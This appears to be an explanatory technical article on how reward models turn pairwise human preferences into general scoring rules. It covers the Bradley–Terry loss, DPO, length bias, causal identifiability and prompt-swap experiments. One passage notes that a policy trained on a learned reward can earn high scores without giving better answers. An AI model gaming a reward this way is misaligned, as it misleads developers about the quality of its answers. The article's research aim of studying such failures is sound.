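# How reward models generalize a pairwise preference beyond the context it was given in

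## What does a pairwise preference teach a reward model?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score, which is higher for answers it rates as better. Developers of large language models use these scores to train assistants on tasks where no program can check the result, such as giving advice or writing a story. The reward model learns from pairwise preferences, each of which records which of two answers to a prompt an annotator marked as better. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores agree with as many of these preferences as possible.

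A preference concerns one prompt, but the reward model later scores answers to prompts that no annotator has seen. Training therefore has to turn judgments about particular cases into general rules, and a rule can apply to cases where the annotators would reject it. For example, someone who picked the longer of two explanations may want length only in explanations. A reward model could learn that restricted rule, or it could learn that longer answers are better in general. Whichever rule it learns affects every assistant that developers train on its scores.

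### From a choice to a trained assistant

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, traces it to 2017 research on tasks whose reward is hard to write by hand, and credits the instruction-following language models of 2022 with making it popular. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable.

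Developers do not let the policy maximize the score freely. The usual objective is the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, π is the policy, π₀ is the model it started from, and β sets the price of moving away from that starting point. Zhao proves that the best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r(x, y)/β) and then rescales, so a modest difference in score can become a large difference in how often an answer appears. A simpler use of the reward model, called best-of-N, leaves the policy as it is: the developer generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

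Nobody can write down a precise loss function for what people want from an assistant, so preferences serve as a proxy, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Comparing answers is also easier for annotators than scoring them. In Zhao's example, a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two answers is more accurate.

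### The Bradley–Terry formula and the training loss

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how scores relate to choices. It makes the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores, the reward gap:

P(annotator prefers A to B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ turns any gap into a probability. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a large positive gap gives a value close to 1. Training then minimizes the average, over all recorded preferences, of

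loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

An annotator compares two answers to the prompt "How do vaccines work?", one of 80 words and one of 240, and picks the longer one. If a partly trained reward model gives the short answer 0.4 and the long answer 1.2, the gap is 0.8. The model therefore assigns the annotator's choice a probability of σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 ≈ 0.37. If the annotator had picked the short answer, the loss would have been −log 0.31 ≈ 1.17. The next training step widens the gap, with a gradient proportional to 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. At a gap of 3, that factor is only about 0.05, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly with confidence barely change it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this property as a built-in concentration on hard examples.

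Adding 10 to both scores would not change the result of this calculation. Zhao shows that the same holds for any constant that depends on the prompt alone, so scores for different prompts have no common zero. For example, in *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran one reward model over three public preference datasets. Answers annotators had chosen in one dataset averaged −4.23, while answers annotators had rejected in another averaged 12.08.

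For the same reason, a prompt affects the loss only when it changes the gap between two answers' scores, as when length adds more to the score under one prompt than under another. Raising or lowering every answer's score by the same amount doesn't change the loss.

### Forms of reward model

The classic reward model is a pretrained language model in which a small layer, often called a head, replaces the part that predicts the next word and outputs one number instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters and reports that larger reward models usually generalize better.

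Other developers use a language model as a judge, which writes its verdict in words. *Omni-Reward* (2025) describes both designs. Its judge reads the prompt and the two answers, writes an explanation and then predicts which answer the annotator preferred. Training rewards the judge when its prediction matches the annotator's recorded choice. Both designs also accept an optional instruction stating what the user prefers, so part of the context can be supplied as ordinary text. A judge that compares two answers ranks them without scoring each one separately. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) points out that this complicates using the judge as a reward for training a policy.

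Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It starts from the result above, that the best policy is the starting model reweighted by e^(r/β), and solves that equation for r:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on x

The last term cancels when two answers share a prompt, so developers can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy on the preferences directly. The policy then contains an implicit reward based on how much more probable training has made an answer. With β at 0.1, the gap of 0.8 from the vaccine example means that training has multiplied the odds of the long answer over the short one by e⁸, or about 3,000. This method uses the same labels as before, so it leaves the same uncertainty about what they mean.

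### Where preferences still supply the reward in 2026

Preferences are now used alongside two other sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) discusses RLHF together with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer against a known solution, and rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a language model applies. Reward models learned from preferences apply almost anywhere but can be opaque, according to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), while automatic checks are reliable but work only when a program can check the outcome.

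In Amazon's recipe, Chang and colleagues follow fine-tuning with training on mathematics and code with automatic checks, then on instruction following with a judge that applies a rubric, then on tasks that require tools. The learned preference reward comes last and covers open-ended quality, where no hard check exists. They put it last to limit how long the policy trains on it, because a policy can learn to earn high scores from such a reward without giving better answers. The stage still raised the win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark on which a language model compares answers with those of a fixed opponent, from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing and from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts.

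Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the text used during reinforcement learning. *Thomson* (2026) describes DPO on pairs of research-agent outputs as a warm start for reinforcement learning. Rubric-based training can still depend on pairwise preferences. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), both the model that writes the rubrics and the judge that applies them learn from such preferences.

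### Two rules that explain the same choice

The scores in the vaccine example, 0.4 for 80 words and 1.2 for 240, fit a rule that adds half a point for every hundred words. This rule is context-free because it values a feature of the answer equally in every context. The scores fit a context-conditional rule equally well, one that adds half a point per hundred words when the prompt asks for an explanation and subtracts half a point when it asks for a single fact. Suppose a user now asks for the year in which Edward Jenner first vaccinated someone against smallpox, and the two answers again differ by 160 words.

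| Prompt | Context-free rule | Context-conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| How do vaccines work? | gap 0.8; long answer wins with probability 0.69 | gap 0.8; long answer wins with probability 0.69 |
| In what year did Jenner first vaccinate someone? | gap 0.8; long answer wins with probability 0.69 | gap −0.8; long answer wins with probability 0.31 |

Both rules have a loss of 0.37 on the pair the annotator judged, so this label gives no reason to choose one over the other. A judged pair of responses to the second prompt would separate them. Under some conditions, though, even a whole dataset provably does not separate such rules.

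The two answers also differ in more than length. The long one probably contains an example and a caveat or two, and perhaps better formatting. Zhao gives a medical case in which the annotator prefers a cautious answer to a shorter one that leaves out a critical caveat. The label doesn't show how much the annotator valued caution and how much concision, or how the same person would judge two longer answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) identifies this as a basic weakness of the Bradley–Terry loss, which fits the label without capturing which qualities decided it. The model has to compensate by pooling many similar pairs, which helps less when the qualities tend to occur together. In one of the datasets that Chang and colleagues examined, chosen answers averaged 1,055 tokens (word fragments) and rejected ones 624. Those averages are as consistent with a preference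 for length as with a preference for whatever the extra text contained.

"Context" here means anything besides the answer itself that a preference may depend on, including the prompt, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), who the user is, what the answer is for, and the setting in which someone reads it. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives examples. The better answer to a technical question may depend on the user's education, to a medical question on whether the user is a doctor, and to an etiquette question on where the user lives. The paper describes annotators as inferring an intent that the prompt only partly states, then judging the answers by that intent. Preferences also depend on the conditions annotators work in. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels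 as judgements that annotators make under instructions, cultural context and time pressure. A reward model can condition only on the context that developers feed into it. If the user's profession decided the choice but isn't in the input, the model cannot learn the rule the annotator followed, however well it is trained.

### Wanted and unwanted transfer

A reward model is meant to apply preferences beyond the prompts that produced them. In the last stage of Amazon's recipe, for example, Chang and colleagues used 75,815 prompts from a public preference dataset but did not train on its answers or labels. The policy generated new answers, and an open reward model supplied every reward. No annotator had judged any of those answers, so every reward depended on generalizing from comparisons of other answers.

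This kind of transfer is desirable when the preference also holds elsewhere. An annotator who rejects an answer about vaccines because it contains a false statement would also reject false statements about tax law or train timetables, so a reward model that learned to value accuracy only in questions about vaccines would be close to useless. One that valued accuracy on nearly every prompt would make few errors, though there are exceptions, such as fiction or a request for wrong options in a quiz.

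A preference for bullet points, by contrast, depends on context. They suit a packing list, but few people would want them in a letter of condolence. The same is true of calling a search tool before answering, one of the behaviors that *Thomson* targets with its preference pairs. This guards against invented sources in a research task but only adds delay when the request is to rephrase a sentence. Spurious transfer occurs when a reward model applies a preference in contexts where the people who gave it would not hold it.

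Pitis and colleagues borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who calls a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to apply under all conceivable circumstances and "non-basic" otherwise. They argue that many preference queries, perhaps most, call for non-basic judgements, because further information could reverse the choice. The record of a preference doesn't include which kind of judgement produced it. A choice made for accuracy and a choice made for bullet points both enter the dataset as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and the loss is calculated the same way for both. Any difference in how far they generalize must come from the other pairs in the dataset, what the underlying language model had already learned, or how developers train the reward model.

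Developers sometimes correct a preference afterwards instead. Chang and colleagues saw answers grow longer over the earlier stages of training without becoming correspondingly more useful, so in the final stage they subtracted a length penalty from the learned reward. As they describe it, the penalty applies to any over-length answer with a positive raw score, whether the user asked for a detailed explanation or a date.

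## Can preference data distinguish a context-dependent rule from a context-free one?

Preference data can separate the two rules only if it includes prompts on which they disagree, such as quick factual questions, and a broad dataset will contain some. A harder problem is that developers usually collect preferences for each pair of answers under only one prompt. An annotator compares two answers to "How do vaccines work?" but never judges the same two as replies to a different request, so the dataset doesn't directly record how their ranking depends on the prompt.

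A function of the answers alone can fit the whole training set if no answer wins one comparison and loses another. For example, a lookup table that gives 1 to every chosen answer and 0 to every rejected one would rank every training pair correctly. The table would be useless on new answers, but a subtler function would still be useful, since an answer usually reveals the question. A paragraph about antibodies is probably a reply to a request for an explanation, and "1796" to a request for a date. A reward model could infer the type of request from the answer without using the prompt.

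### A worked example with 100 pairs

Consider 100 distinct pairs, each with its own prompt and two answers of different length. In 80 of them the prompt asks for an explanation and the annotator picked the longer answer. In the other 20 it asks for a quick fact and the annotator picked the shorter one. A length-only rule gives the longer answer the same advantage g on every prompt, so its average Bradley–Terry loss is

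loss(g) = −0.8 log σ(g) − 0.2 log σ(−g)

The context-free rule has the lowest loss when σ(g) equals 0.8, the share of pairs that the longer answer wins. The reward gap g between the longer and shorter answers is then ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39, on every prompt. This rule ranks 80 of the 100 pairs correctly and has a loss of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The context-conditional rule favors longer answers on explanation prompts and shorter ones on quick-fact prompts, so it ranks all 100 pairs correctly. Its loss is 0.05 with gaps of 3 and approaches zero as the gaps widen.

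The advantage of the conditional rule depends on the mix of prompts:

| Explanation / quick-fact prompts | Best gap, length-only rule | Loss, length-only rule | Accuracy, length-only rule | Accuracy, conditional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | grows without limit | approaches 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 80 / 20 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 80% | 100% |
| 60 / 40 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 60% | 100% |
| 50 / 50 | 0 | 0.69 | 50% | 100% |

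If all the prompts ask for explanations, the context-dependent and context-free rules can give every pair the same reward gap, and no number of such pairs will distinguish them. If half the prompts favor longer answers and half favor shorter ones, length alone predicts nothing, so a reward model can improve on guessing only by using the prompt or something else in the answers. The mix of answers can also affect the learned reward. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no Bradley–Terry reward reproduces the true preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on the distribution from which developers sample the answers.

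Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't help the length-only rule, because a million pairs at 80 to 20 would give the same gap of ln 4. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, describe a more general version for DPO, assuming the implicit reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, some of which reflect quality while others are spurious. Training gives weight to a spurious feature if chosen answers have more of it on average, or if it is correlated with a feature that reflects quality. Both conditions are properties of the distribution, so they persist with unlimited data from it. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports a similar pattern in experiments with 200 to 2,000 preference queries. Standard methods improved only marginally as the data grew, which the paper attributes to the extra samples reinforcing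 the same spurious features.

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in a spurious feature. A tie trains the reward model to give that feature no value on that prompt. Ties suit a feature that never matters, such as a stock opening phrase. Length does matter in the worked example, so ties would be the wrong labels there.

Even the 50/50 dataset cannot distinguish the conditional rule from one alternative, the function that infers the type of request from the answer. Ruling out that function requires a preference reversal, in which annotators rank the same two answers in opposite orders under two prompts. For example, they might prefer the 240-word account of vaccines when the prompt asks for a full explanation and the 80-word account when it asks for a short summary. A function of the answers alone gives the pair the same score gap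 under both prompts, so it must get one of the preferences wrong.

### The causal graph of Liu and colleagues

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) expresses the problem as a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The prompt and the two answers determine a contextual signal, S, which is how much better one answer meets the prompt's needs. The answers alone determine a context-free artifact, A, such as a difference in length, bold type or stock phrases. S affects the annotator's label, C, and the two hypotheses differ in whether the graph also has an arrow from A to C.

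In this scheme, a preference for length in explanations belongs to S, because computing it requires the prompt. A preference for length everywhere belongs to A. Proposition 3.1 states that ordinary reward-model training cannot always distinguish the two hypotheses. The proof writes the probability that the first answer wins as follows (omitting a noise term):

P(C = 1) = σ( b·S + c·A + d )

If c is zero, the artifact has no effect. Now let S and A be perfectly correlated, so that A = kS + m for some positive k. Then

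b·S + d = (b − k)·S + A + (d − m)

The left side gives the artifact a weight of zero and the right side gives it a weight of one, but both produce the same probability for every pair, so no label can distinguish them. For example, if b = 3, d = 0 and A = 2S + 1, then 3S equals S + A − 1.

Perfect correlation is an extreme case, and the proposition is only that the hypotheses are "not always distinguishable". In the worked example, let A be +1 if the first answer is longer and −1 if it is shorter, and let S be +1 if the first answer suits the prompt better and −1 if it does not. With the answers in random order, the correlation between S and A is 1 when all the prompts ask for explanations, 0.6 in the 80/20 mix and 0 in the even mix. The proof covers only the first case. In the other two, the labels contain evidence against the length-only rule, and the question is whether training uses it.

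In the mixture of about 700,000 preferences that Liu and colleagues used, the chosen answer was the longer one only around 60% of the time, so a rule that counted tokens would have scored about 60%. They also added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen answers and none of the rejected ones. They then tested reward models with best-of-N selection, using 8 or 64 answers per prompt and adding the same prefix to a random 5% to 50% of them. The ordinary reward model selected prefixed answers more often than one trained with extra examples that paired prompts with answers to other prompts. The ordinary model's training labels supported rewarding the prefix, because the answer with the planted prefix was always the chosen one.

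Liu and colleagues want a reward model to ignore A, the features of a response that don't depend on the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that this assumes such features are spurious. The assumption fits stock phrases well but fits coherent grammar less well, because annotators want coherent grammar on almost every prompt and a reader can check it without seeing the prompt.

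Other papers separate features the reward should depend on from features it should ignore. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, divide features into generalizable ones, on which the true reward depends, and spurious ones, such as verbosity and an agreeable tone. A reward model can lower the Bradley–Terry loss by using either kind to widen the reward gap between preferred and rejected responses. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) likewise separates causal factors from non-causal ones, such as length, and requires the reward to stay the same when the non-causal factors change. In the worked example, length fits neither category because it decides every label, but in opposite directions on the two kinds of prompt, and a reward model that ignored it could do no better than guess.

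### Changes to the reward that no label can detect

Preference data cannot distinguish some reward functions from each other, however varied the prompts are. One example is a pair that differs only by the prompt-dependent constant Zhao describes. Adding any function of the prompt, f(x), to every answer's score leaves the reward gap unchanged, so every label keeps the same likelihood. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves this for rankings of any number of answers, and also proves that the best policy under the usual training objective stays the same. The shift multiplies the weight of every answer to a prompt by the same factor, e^(f(x)/β), which cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to one.

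The ambiguity matters in practice when developers compare scores across reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, wanted to take the median score of several models, which is meaningless if each model has its own f(x). They added a small penalty that pushes the two scores in each training pair to sum to zero. Comparing answers to different prompts would also set the relative score levels of those prompts, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that the theory allows such comparisons.

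For the choice between the two rules, it helps to write the reward as a sum of three parts:

r(x, y) = f(x) + h(y) + k(x, y)

Here h(y) is the prompt-free reward, which depends only on the answer, and k(x, y) is the part that depends on how the answer suits the prompt. The labels cannot determine f. They do constrain h + k, but if each answer appears with only one prompt, they don't determine how that sum is split between h and k. For example, if an answer has a combined value of 1.2, all of it could come from h, which would give the answer the same value under any other prompt, or all of it could come from k, in which case the value under other prompts could be zero.

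A score that changes with the prompt is also weak evidence of a conditional rule. The change may come entirely from f, and then every ranking stays the same. Only a change in the gap between two answers' scores shows that the new prompt changed their relative value.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that such changes should be common, because the prompt rarely just adds a constant to the reward. In their example, the reward peaks at an ideal level of conciseness, which is higher for a summary than for creative writing. Suppose the two ideals are 0.8 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reward is minus the squared distance from the ideal. An answer with conciseness 0.7 then beats one with 0.3 as a summary (−0.01 to −0.25) but loses to it as creative writing (−0.09 to −0.01). A rule that scores conciseness the same way for every prompt can't fit both comparisons.

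### Preference learning as causal inference

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the prompt and the two answers as a treatment, as in a medical trial, and the label as its outcome. Each annotator would have given some label to every other combination of prompt and answers, but the dataset records only the combinations that the annotator judged. The authors give three conditions that together allow the recorded labels to stand in for the missing ones:

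- The recorded label is the one the annotator would give to that combination (consistency).
- No unrecorded factor affects both which texts an annotator sees and how the annotator judges them (unconfoundedness).
- Every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing (positivity).

Text data can't meet the third condition, since any dataset is missing almost every possible combination of texts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with a weaker condition, latent positivity. If a set of features of the texts captures everything that affects the reward, the data needs to cover only the combinations of those features. In the worked example, these features are the type of request and the lengths of the two answers. The 80/20 mix covers both types of request, while the dataset of only explanation prompts lacks half the combinations.

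Thin coverage causes trouble even when no combination is entirely missing. An experiment tested this with UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset whose answers are rated for truthfulness and for following instructions. The preference labels came from a known reward that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction following three quarters, and the correlation between the two ratings varied across training sets. The reward models were then tested on new pairs with the same correlation as in training and on pairs with a negative correlation.

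| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The values in the middle column barely change, so a developer who tested only on data like the training data would see little sign of the problem. The two ratings have a correlation of 0.63 in UltraFeedback as a whole, close to the value in the third row. However, this experiment concerns two features of the answer, and the prompt plays no special part in it.

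Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the role of context more directly in a second experiment. They used the HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged one set of prompts for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Other researchers had added synthetic labels so that each pair had a verdict on both objectives. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three designs of reward model, each with the applicable objective as an input. When the training data included each objective only with its original set of prompts, all three designs scored below 55% on pairs that combined an objective with the other set. Accuracy rose as the training data included more of these combinations. Without them, the models failed to learn the effect of the relevant context, even though it was an input, because it never varied independently of the prompt.

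The paper describes its conditions as sufficient but not necessary. Data from several sources whose correlations differ may identify the reward under weaker assumptions.

### What decides between the rules that remain

When the labels fit several rules, the rule the model learns depends on which one training reaches first. The Bradley–Terry loss does not inherently favor the length-only rule. At the start of training on the 80/20 data, the reward gap in every pair is zero, so each pair contributes 0.5 in magnitude to the gradient. For a length feature, the explanation prompts contribute 40 and the quick-fact prompts −10, for a total of 30. For a feature that combines length with the type of request, all 100 contributions have the same sign and total 50. If both features were equally prominent in the network, the model would learn the conditional rule faster.

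The length feature and the combined feature are unlikely to be equally prominent, because the combined feature requires the network to identify what the prompt asks for and relate it to the answer. In a simple linear model, a feature at half strength contributes to the gap a quarter as fast, since its strength affects both the gradient and the resulting score. At half strength, the combined feature would develop at a rate of 12.5, against 30 for length. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simpler functions first. The 20 errors left by the length-only rule would still push the model toward the conditional rule, but reward-model training is short. Liu and colleagues made one pass over their preference data, and Christian and colleagues made two.

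Test results are consistent with reward models relying on simple features. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) trained two Qwen3 models with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and tested them on RM-Bench, a benchmark of reward-model accuracy. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 91.3% on the easy comparisons and 41.3% on the hard ones, where surface cues are a poor guide to quality and guessing would score 50%. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 90.3% and 49.8%. The smaller model's below-chance score suggests that it relied on a cue that favored the worse response. The score does not show whether the model failed to learn a conditional rule or whether HelpSteer3, the training dataset, contained too few examples to teach one.

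The available shortcuts also depend on the type of prompt. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, another benchmark for reward models, for surface features that predict which answer is the chosen one. In the Focus subset, length and formatting mostly predicted that an answer was rejected. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features was a significant predictor. These are test data, but training sets drawn mostly from different kinds of prompt would also offer different shortcuts.

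A reward model's scores also depend on the pretrained language model it was built on. Christian and colleagues compared ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma, Meta's and Google's open model families. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships. The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words before any reward training.

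To isolate the cause, the researchers trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 preferences, the difference between the two narrowed early, then stabilized about a third of the way through training without closing. On a second dataset, offsetting most of the difference took roughly 100,000 preferences. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. One-word answers about values are very different from the choice between length rules, but these results show how the base model can influence a reward model's judgments where the preference data provides little information. The same influence could favor a conditional rule if a language model has already learned that questions about dates usually get short answers.

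Even pretraining runs that differ only in their random seed can lead to different reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, using a different seed for each version to set the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version five times, giving 25 reward models per size for each task. At the largest size, accuracy on held-out summarization preferences averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time, on both summarization and helpfulness and at every size.

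Reward models can still vary when they share the same base model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) froze a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and trained ten scoring heads, each with about 2,000 parameters, on the same preferences. Their scores differed by more than a constant shift.

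## What happens to the scores when the prompt is removed or replaced?

A simple test of which rule a trained reward model has learned is to keep two answers fixed, change the prompt and see whether the gap between their rewards changes. This requires no new labels.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, measured how replacing the prompt affects QRM-Llama3-8B, a publicly released reward model. They calculated the reward gap between each pair of answers under the original prompt, then under prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. On both datasets they used, the gaps under random prompts centered on their original values, so an answer that won by a wide margin under its own prompt typically won by about the same margin under a random one.

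This result is limited because both datasets were part of the model's training data. Training had already widened the score gaps between these particular answers, and the model may have partly memorized them. An average over random prompts can also hide a rare reversal. If one replacement prompt in a hundred turned a gap of 0.8 into −0.8 and the rest left it unchanged, the average would still be 0.784.

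### Dividing the reward gap

Mao and colleagues went on to measure how much of a gap depends on the prompt. They write the gap between answers A and B as a sum:

gap(x, A, B) = free(A, B) + related(x, A, B)

The prompt-free part is Mao and colleagues' term for the preference the reward model would have if the prompt were unknown, and the prompt-related part is whatever the prompt adds. Many splits satisfy this equation. To choose one, the paper requires that the preference implied by the prompt-related part carry no information about the reward model's average preference between the two answers. Among the splits that meet this condition, it takes the one whose prompt-related preference is most uncertain before the prompt is known. The paper proves that the following condition gives such a split:

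average over x of σ( gap(x, A, B) − free(A, B) ) = 1/2

Subtracting the prompt-free part, free(A, B), makes the reward model's probability of choosing A over B average one half across prompts. This average falls steadily as free(A, B) rises, so only one value satisfies the condition, and a binary search finds it without training another model.

The two accounts of how vaccines work, one of 240 words and one of 80, can serve as an example. Suppose that two prompts are equally likely and that three reward models give the longer account these advantages:

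| Reward model | Gap, "How do vaccines work?" | Gap, "Briefly, how do vaccines work?" | Prompt-free part | Prompt-related parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 and 0 |
| Conditional | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 and −0.8 |
| Mixed | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 and −0.6 |

For the mixed model, suppose scores run from 0 to 2, so that the prompt-free part must lie between −2 and 2. The search starts at the midpoint, 0, where the average of σ(1.4) and σ(0.2) is 0.68. This is above the target of one half, so the prompt-free part must be above 0. At 1, the average of σ(0.4) and σ(−0.8) is 0.45, which is too low. At 0.5 it is 0.57, which is too high, and further halving leads to 0.8, where σ(0.6) and σ(−0.6) average exactly one half. The mixed model responds to the word "briefly", but its general preference for the longer account is strong enough that the longer account still scores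 higher.

Averaging each answer's score over prompts and subtracting is simpler but can mislead, as Mao and colleagues show. In their example, A scores a million and B scores 0 under one prompt in a thousand, while A scores 0 and B scores 1 under all the others. The averages are 1,000 for A and 0.999 for B, even though B is better under 99.9% of prompts. The even-odds condition gives a prompt-free gap of about 1 in B's favor, because the logistic function limits how much any single prompt can count.

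The result depends heavily on which prompts go into the average and their weights. Ideally, each prompt's weight reflects how likely it was to produce those two answers. Developers can calculate this when they generated the answers with their own language model. For other datasets, the paper gives the original prompt a fixed weight p and divides the rest equally among randomly chosen prompts. For the conditional model in the table, the prompt-free part is then 0 when p is 0.5, 0.66 when p is 0.9 and 0.8 when p is 1. The reward model is the same in all three cases and follows the context-conditional rule perfectly.

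Mao and colleagues name the additive form as their main limitation. They illustrate the problem with a reward that multiplies an answer's length, relative to the average, by its suitability for the prompt, which is 1 for the better answer and 0.1 for the worse. If the average length is 160 words, the 240-word account has a length factor of 1.5 and the 80-word account 0.5. The gap is 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.45 when the prompt favors the longer account and 1.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.35 when it favors the shorter one. Weighting the two prompts equally gives a prompt-free part of 0.55, although the length factors differ by 1.0. In this reward, the value of extra length varies with the prompt, so no single number can describe it. Mao and colleagues accept that their values may be inaccurate and do not use the prompt-related part as a score. In a simulation of the multiplicative case, most pairs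 whose chosen answer was shorter still received lower prompt-free gaps, so the split remained a rough guide to length bias.

Mao and colleagues also used the split to track how length bias develops during training. They built a training set from SHP, a dataset of Reddit preferences, so that the chosen answer was the longer one in 80% of pairs, and trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on it in the ordinary way. The prompt-related gaps grew gradually, while the prompt-free gaps grew much faster in pairs whose chosen answer was longer and fell in the others. This fits the account that a reward model learns a simple feature of the answers before it learns to use the prompt.

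A second training set included reversals. To some prompts the researchers added a request for the longest or shortest possible response, whichever favored the originally rejected answer, and they swapped the label. Ordinary training again produced gaps that the prompt-free part dominated, this time in favor of the originally rejected answers. Average accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% after training on the original data alone. The added requests made the relevant context explicit, yet the model still learned mostly from the answers. (The purpose of the split is to choose which pairs to train on, and doing so recovered most of the lost accuracy.)

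### Deleting the question from a mathematics problem

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed the prompt in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. Their reward models estimate the probability that a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. The models were trained on solutions labeled right or wrong, not on preferences, so the results apply to Bradley–Terry reward models only by analogy.

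Xu and colleagues had a language model write several solutions to each problem and a reward model choose the one it scored highest. They repeated the test with the question deleted, and again with the questions shuffled so that solutions appeared under the wrong questions. The table gives average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks, in percent. An outcome model judges whole solutions, while a process model judges each step.

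| Solutions from | Reward model | No selection | With question | Question deleted | Questions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, best of 16 | Skywork 1.5B, process | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, best of 16 | Skywork 7B, process | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, best of 8 | Llama 3.1 8B, outcome | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, best of 8 | Llama 3.1 8B, process | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

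The drop from 66.5% to 66.1% after the prompt was deleted is about a fifth of the 2.1 points that selection had added. The Llama outcome model lost 3.0 of the 10.4 points it had added, nearly 30%. Even so, every reward model kept most of its benefit without seeing the problem.

Shuffling the questions did more damage than deleting them in every row. With the Llama models, choosing under the wrong question was worse than not choosing at all. In a separate comparison using the smaller Skywork model, Xu and colleagues measured how much individual scores changed. Deleting the question changed them least, shuffling changed them more, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed them most, especially on GSM8K, a set of word problems. A reward model that ignored the question would not have reacted to any of these changes, so these models evidently use the question when it is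 present, although they can also work without it.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the models check whether a text is consistent instead of understanding the problem. Another explanation is that the solutions contain most of the problem, since a worked solution usually begins by restating the quantities given. A reader could check much of the arithmetic without the original question. Changing the numbers in the question makes it contradict the solution, and a good grader should react to that. The researchers measured only how much the score changed, so the comparison doesn't show how often it moved in the right direction.

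### Lower scores with the same gap

Later tests on preference-based reward models seem at first to contradict the result for QRM-Llama3-8B. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) scored answers from HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated answers, each under its own prompt and four random ones. Across six reward models with seven to eight billion parameters, the wrong prompts lowered scores by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations. Answers scored highest under their own prompt 88% to 99% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

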